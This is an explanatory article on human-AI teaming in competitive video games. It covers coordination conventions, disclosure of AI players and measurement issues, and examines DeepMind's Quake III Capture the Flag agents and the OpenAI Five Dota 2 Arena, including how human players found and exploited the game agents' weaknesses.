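# Human-AI teaming in competitive team video games: how people adapt to and communicate with artificial teammates and opponents

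## What a mixed team is and how adaptation to an AI partner is measured

In competitive team video games, two or more sides play against each other, and the players on a side win or lose together. Most players are people, but some are bots, artificial players that either follow rules written by a programmer or have learned to play through training. A bot that controls its own character on the same side as a person is an AI teammate, and a team with at least one person and at least one AI teammate is a mixed team. Bots have filled empty places in these games since the 1990s. Some recent bots can compete with expert players, so researchers have begun to study what people do and come to believe when a teammate or opponent is artificial.

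Players on the same side can depend on one another to different degrees. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five quite different kinds of team and doubt that findings carry over from one kind to another. They borrow four grades of dependence from psychology. Members may add up their separate contributions (pooled), wait for one another's output (sequential), trade actions back and forth in pairs (reciprocal), or all act together as a unit (intensive). One match can contain all four. Two players gathering gold at opposite ends of a map barely depend on each other, but a minute later they may need each other to survive a fight.

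### What the games ask of teammates

In a team shooter, each player sees through a character's eyes and moves through buildings and corridors with a gun. Aiming is an individual skill, but teammates have to coordinate who enters a room first, who watches the door behind, and who carries the flag or the bomb. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) treats coordinated movement as a critical part of high-level play. Fights often last only a second or two, so teammates have little time to discuss them.

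A multiplayer online battle arena, or MOBA, is slower and more specialised. Two teams, usually of five, fight to destroy each other's base. *Understanding competitive skill in league of legends* (Hojaji, McIlroy and colleagues, 2026) describes the League of Legends map as three lanes with a jungle between them, where a team cannot see enemies in areas it has not revealed. Matches in the genre last roughly 20 to 45 minutes according to *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches* (2022), and the characters' abilities differ so much that one player deals damage, another absorbs it and a third supports the rest. If a player neglects their role, teammates cannot easily cover it. Teammates are often strangers, and most of the Dota 2 teams in *Large-scale study of social network structure and team performance* (2017) played only one match together. People in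 this genre, like bots, therefore normally work with unfamiliar partners.

In a battle royale, many players, alone or in small squads, land on one map, search for weapons and fight until one player or squad remains. Squad members share equipment, revive one another and have to agree on when to fight or hide. Opponents are numerous and mostly out of sight, so a player may meet each one only briefly, which makes it hard to tell whether that opponent is a person.

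### Scripted bots and trained agents

A scripted bot follows handwritten rules, such as shooting a visible enemy or retreating when health is low. Its designer can build human habits into it, and a person can usually work out what it will do. The Counter-Strike researchers, however, considered it impractical to write movement rules for every situation on the popular maps, so they trained a model to imitate 123 hours of professional play. Human judges rated its movement as more human-like than that of commercial bots and expert-scripted controllers.

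In self-play, an agent learns without human examples by playing with and against copies or past versions of itself. It acts almost at random at first, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Over a very large number of games, this can produce an excellent player, but one that has only had versions of itself as partners.

An agent that assumes a human will play perfectly suffers little harm in a competitive game, but can do badly in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks a branch worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, and collects 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative game, it picks the branch worth 8 with a perfect partner, but the human errs and both receive 1. The best-known successes of mixed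 teams at the time were in Dota 2 and Quake III's Capture the Flag mode. Carroll and colleagues concluded that these may have come from the agents' individual ability rather than from coordination with people.

### Conventions, and why strong players can be poor partners

Two players who make no mistakes can still fail together if they follow different conventions. A convention is a shared habit, such as which player attacks first, that works only because all teammates follow it. Often several conventions would work equally well, and *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) reports that self-play can settle on any of several incompatible ones.

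*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest demonstration. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. If the levers are indistinguishable, they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, two strangers who reason carefully should both choose it because it is the only one that stands out. They then score 0.9, whereas guessing among the other nine would yield about 0.11 on average. Pairs trained together through self-play instead settle on one of the full-value levers. They score 1.0 with each other but fail with any partner whose training settled on a different lever.

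Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) places it within the wider problem of ad hoc teamwork, where players also lack prior coordination but may adjust to each other as they play.

Hu and colleagues measured how much scores fall with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. One kind of self-play agent averaged 23.97 with its training partner and 2.52 with separately trained agents of the same kind. Hu and colleagues then changed the training so that each agent's partner saw the card colours randomly relabelled, which stops a pair from giving private meanings to particular colours. Twenty members of a board-game club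 each played one game with an agent of this new type, averaging 15.75, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. This was not the self-play agent that scored 2.52. It had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of its own kind, which suggests that playing well with unfamiliar AI partners does not guarantee playing well with people.

Carroll and colleagues observed such mismatches in a simplified version they built of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They paired 60 people with agents of three types. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, agents circled the counter in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Agents trained with a model of human play did better than the self-play types in three of the five kitchens and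 about as well as the best of them in the other two.

People rely heavily on conventions, so conventions should not be considered a defect. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) computed the chance that each card played in a large set of Hanabi games would fail, given the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and compared it with what happened. Human plays failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. The gap was about 22 points for the most convention-reliant agent in the series, yet that agent scored 24.16, against 18.52 for the average human game. The gap therefore measures something other than skill. It may not measure conventions alone, since a partner who happens to hint at playable cards also widens it, and the human games came from a community that teaches its conventions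 to newcomers. Much of the human gap came from hints that pointed to a card other than the one they touched, which none of the agents had learned to use.

Training methods have improved since 2020 but have not solved the problem. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that self-play across many different layouts still produced agents that did worse with unfamiliar partners. When they varied both the layouts and the training partners, 73 people scored higher with the resulting agent than with five earlier types, and rated it better at adapting to them. This is real progress, but it was shown in a two-player kitchen game, which is very different from a five-a-side match against opponents.

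### Coordinating with and without messages

Teammates can coordinate through explicit communication or implicit coordination. Explicit communication is any message sent to a teammate, whether a map signal, a fixed command, text or speech. In implicit coordination, a player watches a teammate and adjusts to their actions without any message. This requires a convention, because a player can learn something from a teammate's movement only if both interpret it the same way.

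An AI teammate that cannot send or read messages may lack something that good human teams use, even if it moves well. *Team Cognition in Sport* cites a study of doubles tennis in which winning pairs spoke about twice as much as losing ones. Hojaji and colleagues compared more than 52,000 League of Legends matches across skill ranks and found that rank accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation in how often teams sent pings, the game's quick map signals, and almost none of the variation in how much they fought. Team psychologists, however, often treat silence as the mark of a practised team. In *Teams in Transition*, Konradt, Schippers and colleagues (2021) followed 175 student teams for two months and reported that implicit coordination was associated with improving performance and explicit coordination with declining performance. But their questionnaire measured explicit coordination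 through statements about having to start over and being confused about the task, so the result may reflect confusion more than talking.

### What players are told, and what it changes

Disclosure is what players are told about which participants are artificial. It comes in four levels:

1. The game labels its AI players.
2. Players know that some participants are artificial, but not which ones.
3. Players are told nothing.
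4. Players are told something false, for example that a bot is a person.

An AI player is unlabelled if the game does not mark it as AI, even if everyone knows that some AI players are present. The AI opponents in PUBG: Battlegrounds are unlabelled. In BotPrize, a contest described in *DRE-Bot* (2018), judges in the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004 knew that some of the other characters were bots and had to work out which. Players who are told nothing about bots may still suspect them anywhere if they have met them before.

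An invented example shows how disclosure can change the way a person plays even when the teammate stays the same. A person and their partner must each choose to push forward or hold back before seeing what the other does. The numbers are the team's chances of winning.

| | Teammate pushes | Teammate holds |
|---|---|---|
| Person pushes | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Person holds | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Let *p* be the probability the person assigns to the teammate pushing. Pushing is worth 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Holding is worth 0.4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 − 0.1*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, and above that the person should push.

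Suppose the person thinks that human teammates push 60 per cent of the time and bots 30 per cent. With a partner who seems human, the person expects a 0.50 chance of winning by pushing and 0.44 by holding, so the person pushes. If the same partner is labelled a bot, the expected chance falls to 0.35 for pushing and rises to 0.47 for holding, so the person holds. If the partner would have pushed either way, the label lowers the team's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4.

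A few observed moves can undo this. Suppose the person believes that any partner is either bold, pushing 80 per cent of the time, or cautious, pushing 20 per cent of the time. A *p* of 0.3 then means a one-in-six chance that the partner is bold. Seeing one push raises *p* to about 0.47, which is not quite enough for the person to push too. A second push raises it to about 0.66, which is enough. How long a label matters therefore depends on how much of the partner's play the person sees and how firmly they held their first belief.

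The table also separates skill from coordination. A more skilful teammate might add 0.2 to the chance of winning in every cell. The person's best choice would still depend on whether *p* exceeds 0.5, because both options improve equally. Coordination determines which cell the pair ends up in. Both pushing and both holding are stable, since neither player gains by switching alone, so a pair can keep holding even though pushing together would win more often.

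### What studies measure

Adaptation is a measurable change in a person's play in response to how a teammate or opponent behaves. To detect it, a researcher must compare the person's play with their own play beside another partner or with other people's play. A person who meets several partners in turn also gets better at the game, so Hu and colleagues alternated the order of their two agents. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one type of agent, but differences between the people in each group can still affect the comparison.

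Win rate, or the score in games without an opponent, is the easiest measure to record, but it mixes skill with coordination. In the invented example, a pair that holds beside the more skilful teammate wins 70 per cent of the time, as often as a pair that pushes beside the weaker one. People can also make up for a passive partner. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) had 36 students play Overcooked with AI agents and counted useful handovers, in which one cook's action set up the other's and helped to deliver a soup. The correlation between score and handovers was 0.81 where the kitchen's layout forced the cooks to cooperate, but 0.19 where one cook could do everything alone. In the latter kitchen, the agents left between 70 and 98 per cent of people's attempts at a handover unanswered. Most competitive games lie between those two kitchens, so a good win rate is not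 enough to establish good teamwork.

In-game actions are the most direct measure of adaptation. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned which route their agent always took to deliver soup and kept out of its way. A log of positions could show that change, but not whether the person had come to understand the agent or had just tired of collisions. The change would also count as adaptation even though only the human adjusted.

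Message counts have a similar limitation. Hojaji and colleagues had only totals for each type of ping, and they warn that these totals don't show whether a ping was a useful signal, an expression of frustration, or spam. Silence is also ambiguous, since it might mean that two players understand each other or that one has given up on the other.

People's ratings of a partner can diverge from the team's results. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with two bots each. The human-AI team's score correlated only weakly with the person's rating of its teamwork (0.35 across all the bots, and 0.20 excluding one that moved at random). People reacted badly to moves that looked plainly wrong, such as playing a card already known to be unplayable. They also knew that every partner was a bot, and might have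 rated the same play differently if they had thought the partner was human. Better questionnaires, such as the scales that *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) tested on 409 participants, can make ratings more consistent, but they still measure people's perceptions.

Time played, meaning how long people stay in a match or how often they return, can be measured without asking players anything. It matters commercially, and it can reveal a dislike that players never put into words. But people also keep playing because of friends, rewards or habit, and an evenly matched game may last longer. Someone who plays an extra hour with an AI teammate may enjoy playing with it or just the wins it brings.

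Laboratory studies can control many of these influences, but their sessions are short and their tasks simple. *Human-autonomy-teaming in e-sports* (2026), an interview study of professional players and coaches of the football game EA FC, argues that competitive gaming is a more natural setting for studying such teams. Real matches have real stakes and practised players, but they also have changing opponents, uneven skill and, quite often, players who are unsure which of the others are human.

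## Capture the Flag: people paired at random with agents in Quake III

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, ran one of the earliest experiments in which people played a team shooter beside agents that had learned the game from scratch. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooter, then assigned the agents and 40 people to random teams. *Science* published the work in May 2019.

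Two teams, usually of two players in this study, start from bases on opposite sides of a map. To score a capture, a player touches the opponents' flag, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be in its place. If the opponents have taken it, the team has to get it back before it can score. Players can shoot ("tag") opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and reappear at their own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The game generated a new map for each match, so players could not rely on memorised routes.

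Each agent received a small colour image of what its character could see, 15 times a second, along with the points the game awards for events such as picking up a flag. It chose among 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. The agents could not send messages to each other or to people, so any coordination had to be implicit.

### Training with changing teammates

DeepMind trained 30 agents at the same time. For each match, the training program picked one agent, drew three others, favoring those of similar skill, and split the four into teams at random. Each agent played about 450,000 matches, or roughly four years of game time.

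Fixed pairs of agents had worked badly. In *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* (Lu, 2019), Jaderberg said that one agent in a fixed pair could become a "freeloader" that sat in a corner doing nothing. An idle agent does well only if its partner can win alone, and a randomly assigned partner may not be able to.

Training aimed to maximise the probability that each agent's team would win, averaged over the maps, teammates and opponents the agent met. The agent's own captures mattered only as a means to winning. But a win or loss came only once in every 4,500 decisions, and the training method discounted future rewards by 1 per cent per decision. At that rate, a reward 4.6 seconds away counted for half its value and one five minutes away for almost nothing, and agents that received only the final result learned nothing.

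Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave the agents rewards during the match, and let the training process find out how large each reward should be. They used 13 events, including "I captured the flag", "teammate captured the flag" and "opponents picked up the flag". Each agent had its own table of weights, *w*, for these events. Training then worked on two levels:

1. Reinforcement learning changed the agent's play to increase the expected sum of 0.99^*t* × *w*(event at step *t*) over a match.
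2. The program regularly compared agents by their estimated chance of winning. A weaker agent copied a stronger one's network and weights, and the program occasionally moved a copied weight up or down by 20 per cent.

Training kept a set of reward weights only if agents trained on it won matches. Early in training, the agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled.

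A side test gives some idea of what each part of the method contributed. Pairs of identical agents collected flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents, which mostly tests whether two players can divide up a route efficiently. Agents trained by ordinary self-play with Quake's standard points scored 9 flags per match. Replacing self-play with the population raised this to 14, the same as the game's scripted bots. Adding learned rewards raised it to 23, and adding a memory that worked at both a fast and a slow timescale raised it to 37. This complete version was DeepMind's For The Win agent. Varied partners accounted for only part of the improvement, at least on this test. Each agent's partner was a copy of itself, so the test didn't measure how well the agent would work with a stranger.

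### Forty people in random teams

The 40 participants all had experience with first-person games and played in five tournaments of eight people. Each person first played two games against mid-level scripted bots. They then played seven games with teammates and opponents drawn at random from the other people, the For The Win agents and a version of those agents without the two-speed memory. None of the agents had trained with a person, so teaming with people was zero-shot coordination.

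The organisers did not tell participants whether they were playing with humans or agents, and did not let them talk to each other. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report whether participants knew that any agents were taking part. The ban on talking put everyone under the same conditions, but it probably hindered human pairs more than the agents, which had never used messages.

Pairs of people captured on average 16 fewer flags per five-minute game than pairs of agents.

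People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent on their own side, and these mixed teams had a 5 per cent chance of winning. Two equally good pairs of agents would each win half their games, so replacing one agent with a person cut a team's chances from 50 per cent to 5. Some press coverage misreported this as an advantage. Kotaku reported that a mixed team had a "five per cent greater win probability" than a team of agents, and took this as a sign that the two players made up for each other's weaknesses. McAloon (2019), in *Researchers pit DeepMind AI against human Quake III players*, wrote that the mixed team won roughly 5 per cent more matches.

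The 5 per cent is also a rough figure, because it represents fewer than 14 wins. Forty people playing seven games each could have taken part in at most 280 games, 5 per cent of which is 14. Those games covered many different line-ups, so only some of them set a mixed team against two agents.

Jaderberg and colleagues thought the result suggested that their agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates such as people. The evidence is weak, because skill alone could produce the same pattern. They rated players with Elo, a system from chess that turns differences in rating into chances of winning, and assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. Under that assumption, if the odds are 19 to 1 against a team with one person, they are 19 × 19, or 361, to 1 against a team of two such people. Mixed teams would then win occasionally and human pairs almost never, even if the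 person and the agent ignored each other completely. Skill alone could also explain Lu's report that mixed pairs did better than pairs of people. Comparing the mixed teams' results with the sum of their members' ratings could have tested for coordination, but the rating method assumed that teams perform as that sum predicts. Carroll and colleagues' suspicion that the agents' success came from individual ability is therefore still reasonable.

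### How much was reflexes and aim?

The agents reacted faster and tagged more accurately than people. When an opponent came into view at close range, they tried to tag it after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. They hit with 80 per cent of their attempts, compared with 48 per cent for people. People were better only at long range, perhaps because they saw a sharper picture. Long-range tags made up 17 per cent of people's successful tags, but only 0.5 per cent of the agents'.

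To see how much accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues cancelled some of the agents' tags in games against mid-level scripted bots. With accuracy reduced to 40 per cent, below the human level, the agents' chance of winning fell from 100 to 90 per cent. At human accuracy they still won more often than people did, although their average margin in flags was about the same. Aim may therefore explain much of the 16-flag gap, but not why the agents won. Slowing their successful tags to 375 milliseconds by the same method made no difference, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85 per cent of games. The agents might have coped better if they had been retrained with these handicaps, but scripted bots are also easier opponents than strong players.

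Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, dealt with the retraining problem in a later experiment by training new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12 per cent. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. This is the best evidence that the agents were better at something other than shooting, most likely positioning. How much people had caught up is less clear, because Jaderberg and colleagues do not separate wins by two people from wins by a person with an agent.

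The 16-flag gap was already in the 2018 preprint, which describes no delayed agents, so it was measured with agents whose reactions had not been delayed. Lu, however, describes the delay as if it had been part of the original tournament.

### Whether this was teamwork

In The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, doubted that the agents were collaborating. He argued that they only responded to what was happening in the game and did not exchange messages as human players do, and added that "strategy and coordination in Quake are simple". Jaderberg did not want to define teamwork, but pointed out that an agent would sometimes wait in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, which makes sense only if it is relying on a teammate.

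The flag that Jaderberg mentions reappears when the teammate scores with it, so a player waiting there can take it again at once. This fits the definition of implicit coordination, and Riedl's objection seems too strong if it means that coordination requires messages. His remark about simplicity may matter more. Waiting for the flag depends on a rule that every player knows, so a person can benefit from it without learning habits particular to the agent. The Hanabi agents that failed with strangers had to agree with their partners on what a hint meant, which the game's rules don't settle. Success with unfamiliar partners in Quake may therefore be weak evidence of success in games where teammates have to choose among several equally good conventions.

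The agents also seem to have become less like human teammates as they improved. About halfway through training, they often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later mostly stopped. Jaderberg and colleagues explain this as a move towards more complementary roles. When the researchers sorted two-second clips of play into 32 types of behaviour, human play most resembled that of the agents after 200,000 games, less than half of their training. A fully trained agent might have left a person carrying the flag without the escort they expected, even if it was doing something more useful elsewhere.

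Nobody reported whether people noticed such things and changed their play. The researchers sorted human play into the same 32 types, but they published only averages and did not compare people teamed with an agent to people teamed with another person. Adaptation by human teammates would have been hard to detect anyway in seven five-minute games with changing partners.

### The survey on collaboration

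The best-known claim about the people in the experiment is that they rated the agents as more collaborative than human participants. The evidence for this is one sentence in Jaderberg and colleagues' 2019 post, which does not include the survey question, scores or number of respondents. The 2018 preprint and its supplement do not mention a survey. Lu reports that players said they preferred AI teammates, also without figures. Czarnecki suggested to her that the agents may have been more goal-directed and cooperative.

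Nobody had told the players who was artificial, so they could not simply have been reacting to a label. They may still have guessed, because a teammate who hits four times out of five is conspicuous. Later experiments examine how such beliefs affect people by hiding or misstating whether a partner is human.

Skill is a more serious problem for the survey, because a teammate who captures many flags helps a person win, and people may well call that collaborative. The human teammates in the comparison were strangers who weren't allowed to speak. But good results don't always make a partner popular. Siu and colleagues found only a weak link between scores and ratings of teamwork in Hanabi. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people who worked with several of five different agents preferred those that took more account of human actions over those that only maximised performance. The Quake players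 may have found the agents considerate, or they may have liked winning. One cannot tell which without the survey question, the scores and a comparison of teammates of equal skill.

### Two testers look for a weakness

The evidence that people adapted to the agents as opponents is much stronger. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers, who could talk freely, to play as a team against two agents to see whether people could find weaknesses to exploit.

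They first played on a single, particularly complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours they were winning consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and gave each other precise instructions so they could carry flags along other paths. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together* pointed out that the main article in *Science* omitted this. Only the supplement describes it.

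The researchers then changed the map for every game, as in training, and the testers found no reliable strategy. After twelve hours of practice, they had won 25 per cent of their games and drawn 6.3 per cent. They won 30 per cent against the agents with the 267-millisecond delay.

The agents stayed the same throughout, so only the people could learn from one game to the next. They mostly learned the agents' habits on the fixed map, which was of little use on other maps. Learning an agent's habits is more useful in Dota 2, because it has one standard map. Thousands of players later searched OpenAI's Dota 2 agents for weaknesses.

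The testers' win rate of 25 per cent was still far better than in the tournament, where no pair of people beat two agents. The testers could talk, while the tournament players had to be silent, but the testers were also professionals, had a regular partner and practised for hours. The experiment did not vary these things separately, so we can't tell how much the talking helped.

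## OpenAI Five: thousands of players with and against one Dota 2 system

In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play Dota 2 with or against the system that had just beaten the game's world champions. OpenAI (2019) said the event might be the largest opportunity yet for people to "knowingly interact with" such a capable agent. Because players knew which of the others were artificial, we cannot separate their reactions to the AI's play from their reactions to the label. The event does show what happens when thousands of people look for weaknesses in an opponent that stays the same, which only two people had tried in the twelve-hour Quake III test.

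### One network in five places

In Dota 2, each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. Creeps, weak soldiers that the game controls, march towards each base along three lanes. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once.

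OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map, so the copies received almost the same information, plus a signal identifying the hero each one controlled. The copies sent no messages, but each received a pooled summary of part of what the other four were processing, which a human teammate cannot access.

The network learned through self-play over ten months, playing 45,000 years of game time by OpenAI's count. It played four out of five games against its current version and the rest against older versions, so that it would keep its ability to beat a wide variety of opponents.

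Training also rewarded the copies for each other's success. If *ρ* is the reward a hero earns itself and *ρ̄* is the average across its team, each copy trained on

(1 − *τ*)*ρ* + *τρ̄*

OpenAI called *τ* "team spirit" and raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training. Suppose one hero dies so that a teammate can escape and collect 200 gold. A hero loses 1 point for dying and gains 0.006 for each unit of gold so, leaving aside some adjustments, the first hero's reward is −1 and the second's is 1.2. The average across the team's five heroes is 0.04. The hero that dies receives −0.69 at *τ* = 0.3 and 0.04 at *τ* = 1, so training favours the sacrifice at the higher value.

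### People in place of some of the copies

OpenAI Five beat the champions, Team OG, by two games to none on 13 April. At the same event, OpenAI held a match between two mixed teams, each made up of two Dota 2 commentators and three copies of the network. Sheever and Blitz played on one team, and Capitalist and ODPixel on the other. OpenAI had not retrained the network to play with people, so this was zero-shot coordination. Its researchers had considered such a match the year before but had assumed it would need dedicated training, and they were very surprised by how well it worked.

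Sheever enjoyed it. "My Viper gave his life for me at some point", she said of the agent playing the hero Viper, and added that human teammates rarely believed in her like that. The agent had trained on its team's average reward, so it would probably have made the same sacrifice for another copy of itself. Its behaviour is therefore not evidence that it had formed a view of Sheever, though it may still have been a good teammate.

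According to OpenAI, its testers felt supported by their AI teammates, learned from them and generally had fun. OpenAI did not say how many testers there were or what it had asked them, and it did not compare their answers with those of people who had played with human strangers or scripted bots. Sheever was comparing the agent with human teammates from memory. The testers also knew that their teammates came from a system that could beat professionals, which may have made them more likely to see a death as a sacrifice than as a blunder.

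In an online thread, however, the writer gwern, who follows AI research and watched the event, called the cooperative play "pretty boring" and doubted that mixed teams of humans and agents would soon outdo teams of agents alone.

The agents may have been easier to play with because they shared some conventions with people. Berner and colleagues noticed that during training the agents began to concentrate gold and other resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams commonly do. But the agents moved their heroes around the map much more often than people, who tend to keep each hero in one area, and they sometimes attacked at low health when a person would have been cautious. A human teammate would have had to get used to these differences, but OpenAI reported no measurements of how people changed their play. Its results also did not settle Carroll and colleagues' doubt about whether such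 successes came from coordination or just from skill.

### What earlier opponents had exploited

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot, in 2017, played one-on-one matches. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) recounts how the professional Pajkatt won a game by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. OpenAI added the item to the bot's training, and the bot later beat stronger players.

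Visitors to a tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three more ways to win. One was to lure dozens of creeps into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell. Another was to buy two items that made the player's hero faster than the bot's at the start. The third, which took a lot of skill, was to land several hits with one spell in a short time at the beginning of the game. People also learned from the bot. A semi-professional tester surprised Arteezy, a top professional, with a strategy learned from the bot.

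OpenAI Five had a more general weakness in long games. Berner and colleagues list twelve games against notable human teams between June and August 2018. The AI won seven, all in under 32 minutes, and lost five, all after more than 35 minutes. Earlier in its training it had favoured large group fights over gathering resources, and it could not recover if it fell behind. When the professional team paiN Gaming beat it in August, OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributed the loss to "high-level strategic pushes" late in the game. One of the other four losses needs a caveat because OpenAI had let the audience choose the AI's heroes.

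OpenAI had also just dropped a rule that suited the AI's style of play. The rule gave each hero its own indestructible courier, which brought it healing items so that it could keep attacking without returning to base. OpenAI did not blame the August losses on this change and thought the AI needed more training, among other things.

By the following spring, surviving into a long game was no longer enough to beat the AI. It won all twelve of the games that Berner and colleagues list from October 2018 onwards, including two that lasted more than 48 minutes. N0tail, one of the OG players it beat in April, still thought OG would start to win "very very reliably" if the team could play fifty games against it. Irpan, who quoted this remark in a blog post, fully expected someone in the public event to find a trick that the AI could not handle.

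### The Arena and its 99.4 per cent

The public event, OpenAI Five Arena, ran from 18 to 21 April 2019. The AI is widely reported to have won 99.4 per cent of its competitive games. Berner and colleagues confirm this, reporting that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, of which the AI won 7,215 and lost 42. But they explain in a footnote that people had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Without those games, the AI won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* lists 4,075 wins but still gives the rate as 99.4 per cent.

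The lower figure probably understates the AI's strength slightly. People often quit when they were losing, some as soon as the two teams had chosen their heroes, so the AI would have won most of the abandoned games anyway. A few probably left for technical or personal reasons. If everyone had played on, its win rate would probably have been between 99.0 and 99.4 per cent.

The abandoned games make up 43 per cent of the total, so they matter more to a study of how people behave than this small difference suggests. Some teams may have quit because their position was hopeless, and others because they knew they were playing against an AI. Separating these reasons would require data on how often similar teams quit when a human team is equally far ahead.

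### How people won

OpenAI switched off the AI's learning for the Arena. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that everyone therefore faced the same opponent, and teams could repeat whatever had worked. It reportedly took 459 games, or a little over six hours, before anyone won. According to ONE Esports, the first winners were Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, who won in 45 minutes.

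Another team later won ten games in a row with one consistent strategy. ONE Esports describes its main parts:

- **Avoiding group fights.** The players attacked buildings along one lane and stayed away from the AI's heroes, a tactic known as split-pushing.
- **Killing creeps early.** Buildings in Dota 2 have a protection that makes them much harder to damage unless attacking creeps are nearby. The players killed the AI's creeps before they reached the base, so its heroes could not break through.
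- **Using invisibility.** Invisible heroes could hit a building and escape, and the AI had not properly learned how to deal with this.
- **Rushing the Ancient.** The players bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once they could reach it. The AI was slow to defend it.

Self-play probably explains much of this weakness. An agent that favours group fights and trains against versions of itself will seldom face an opponent that avoids them. Before the Arena, a commenter in gwern's thread noted that split-pushing is the usual answer to an early group attack, but that the 17-hero pool excluded the heroes best suited to it. The ten-win team still managed to split-push with the heroes available.

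The AI also had trouble controlling what each side could see, a flaw N0tail had already identified. When nadipity and other OpenAI developers took questions on Reddit during the event, one player asked why the AI placed four wards, items that reveal part of the map, in the same spot. The developers replied that a handwritten script bought the wards, and that the AI might be dropping them just to make room for better items. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, conceded that "scripted components are a clear weakness that won't change with training", but thought the AI could learn to handle invisibility.

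Few people could take advantage of this. According to GamesBeat, the 115 players who won at least one competitive game had an average rating of 6,500, and 63 per cent of them were in Immortal, the game's highest rank. Brockman said that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against scripted bots. That seems fair, although a strategy that wins ten games in a row is still an exploit for players who can carry it out.

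### One team or a whole community?

Players shared their findings on Reddit and Discord, and Brockman described the Dota 2 community as teaming up to catalogue every weakness. The results give less support than the anecdotes to the idea that thousands of people gradually learned to beat the AI together.

Berner and colleagues count 29 teams that won at least once. One team won ten of the 42 games that humans won, leaving 32 wins for the other 28 teams. Since each of those teams won at least once, only four wins were repeats, so at least 24 teams won exactly once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) claims that three other teams won three in a row, which these figures rule out unless Engadget counted teams differently. If the winning strategy did spread, few other teams won with it more than once.

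The timing of the wins is also weak evidence that people learned to beat the system. WIN.gg reports that only three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games. If each had won once, people won 0.3 per cent of those games and 0.6 per cent of the rest. But if their chance of winning had been 42 in 7,257 throughout, they would still have won three or fewer of the first 1,000 games about one time in six, and would have had about a 7 per cent chance of winning none of the first 458. Stronger teams may also have joined later.

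There is good evidence that one team learned to beat a fixed opponent, but only a hint that the wider community was improving against it. Showing wider learning would require following the same teams over time. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 per cent of their games. If that figure pools all their games, these teams played about 175 in total, or about six each, compared with 2.3 for the average team. Persistence may have helped them win, but good teams also had more reason to keep playing.

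### The cooperative games

People played 35,466 games alongside the AI, nearly five times as many as they played against it, according to OpenAI's final totals as reproduced by Packt Hub. WIN.gg gives 18,689 participants for the cooperative mode and 15,019 for the competitive one. Some people probably played both, since these add up to more than the 30,937 players in OpenAI's totals. Berner and colleagues later thanked 39,356 players, and it is unclear why this number is so much higher.

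No outcome data for the cooperative games seem to have been published. OpenAI's totals give wins and losses for the competitive mode but only the number of games for the cooperative one. OpenAI had said that a public leaderboard would automatically show the results of all games, so the company presumably knew who had won.

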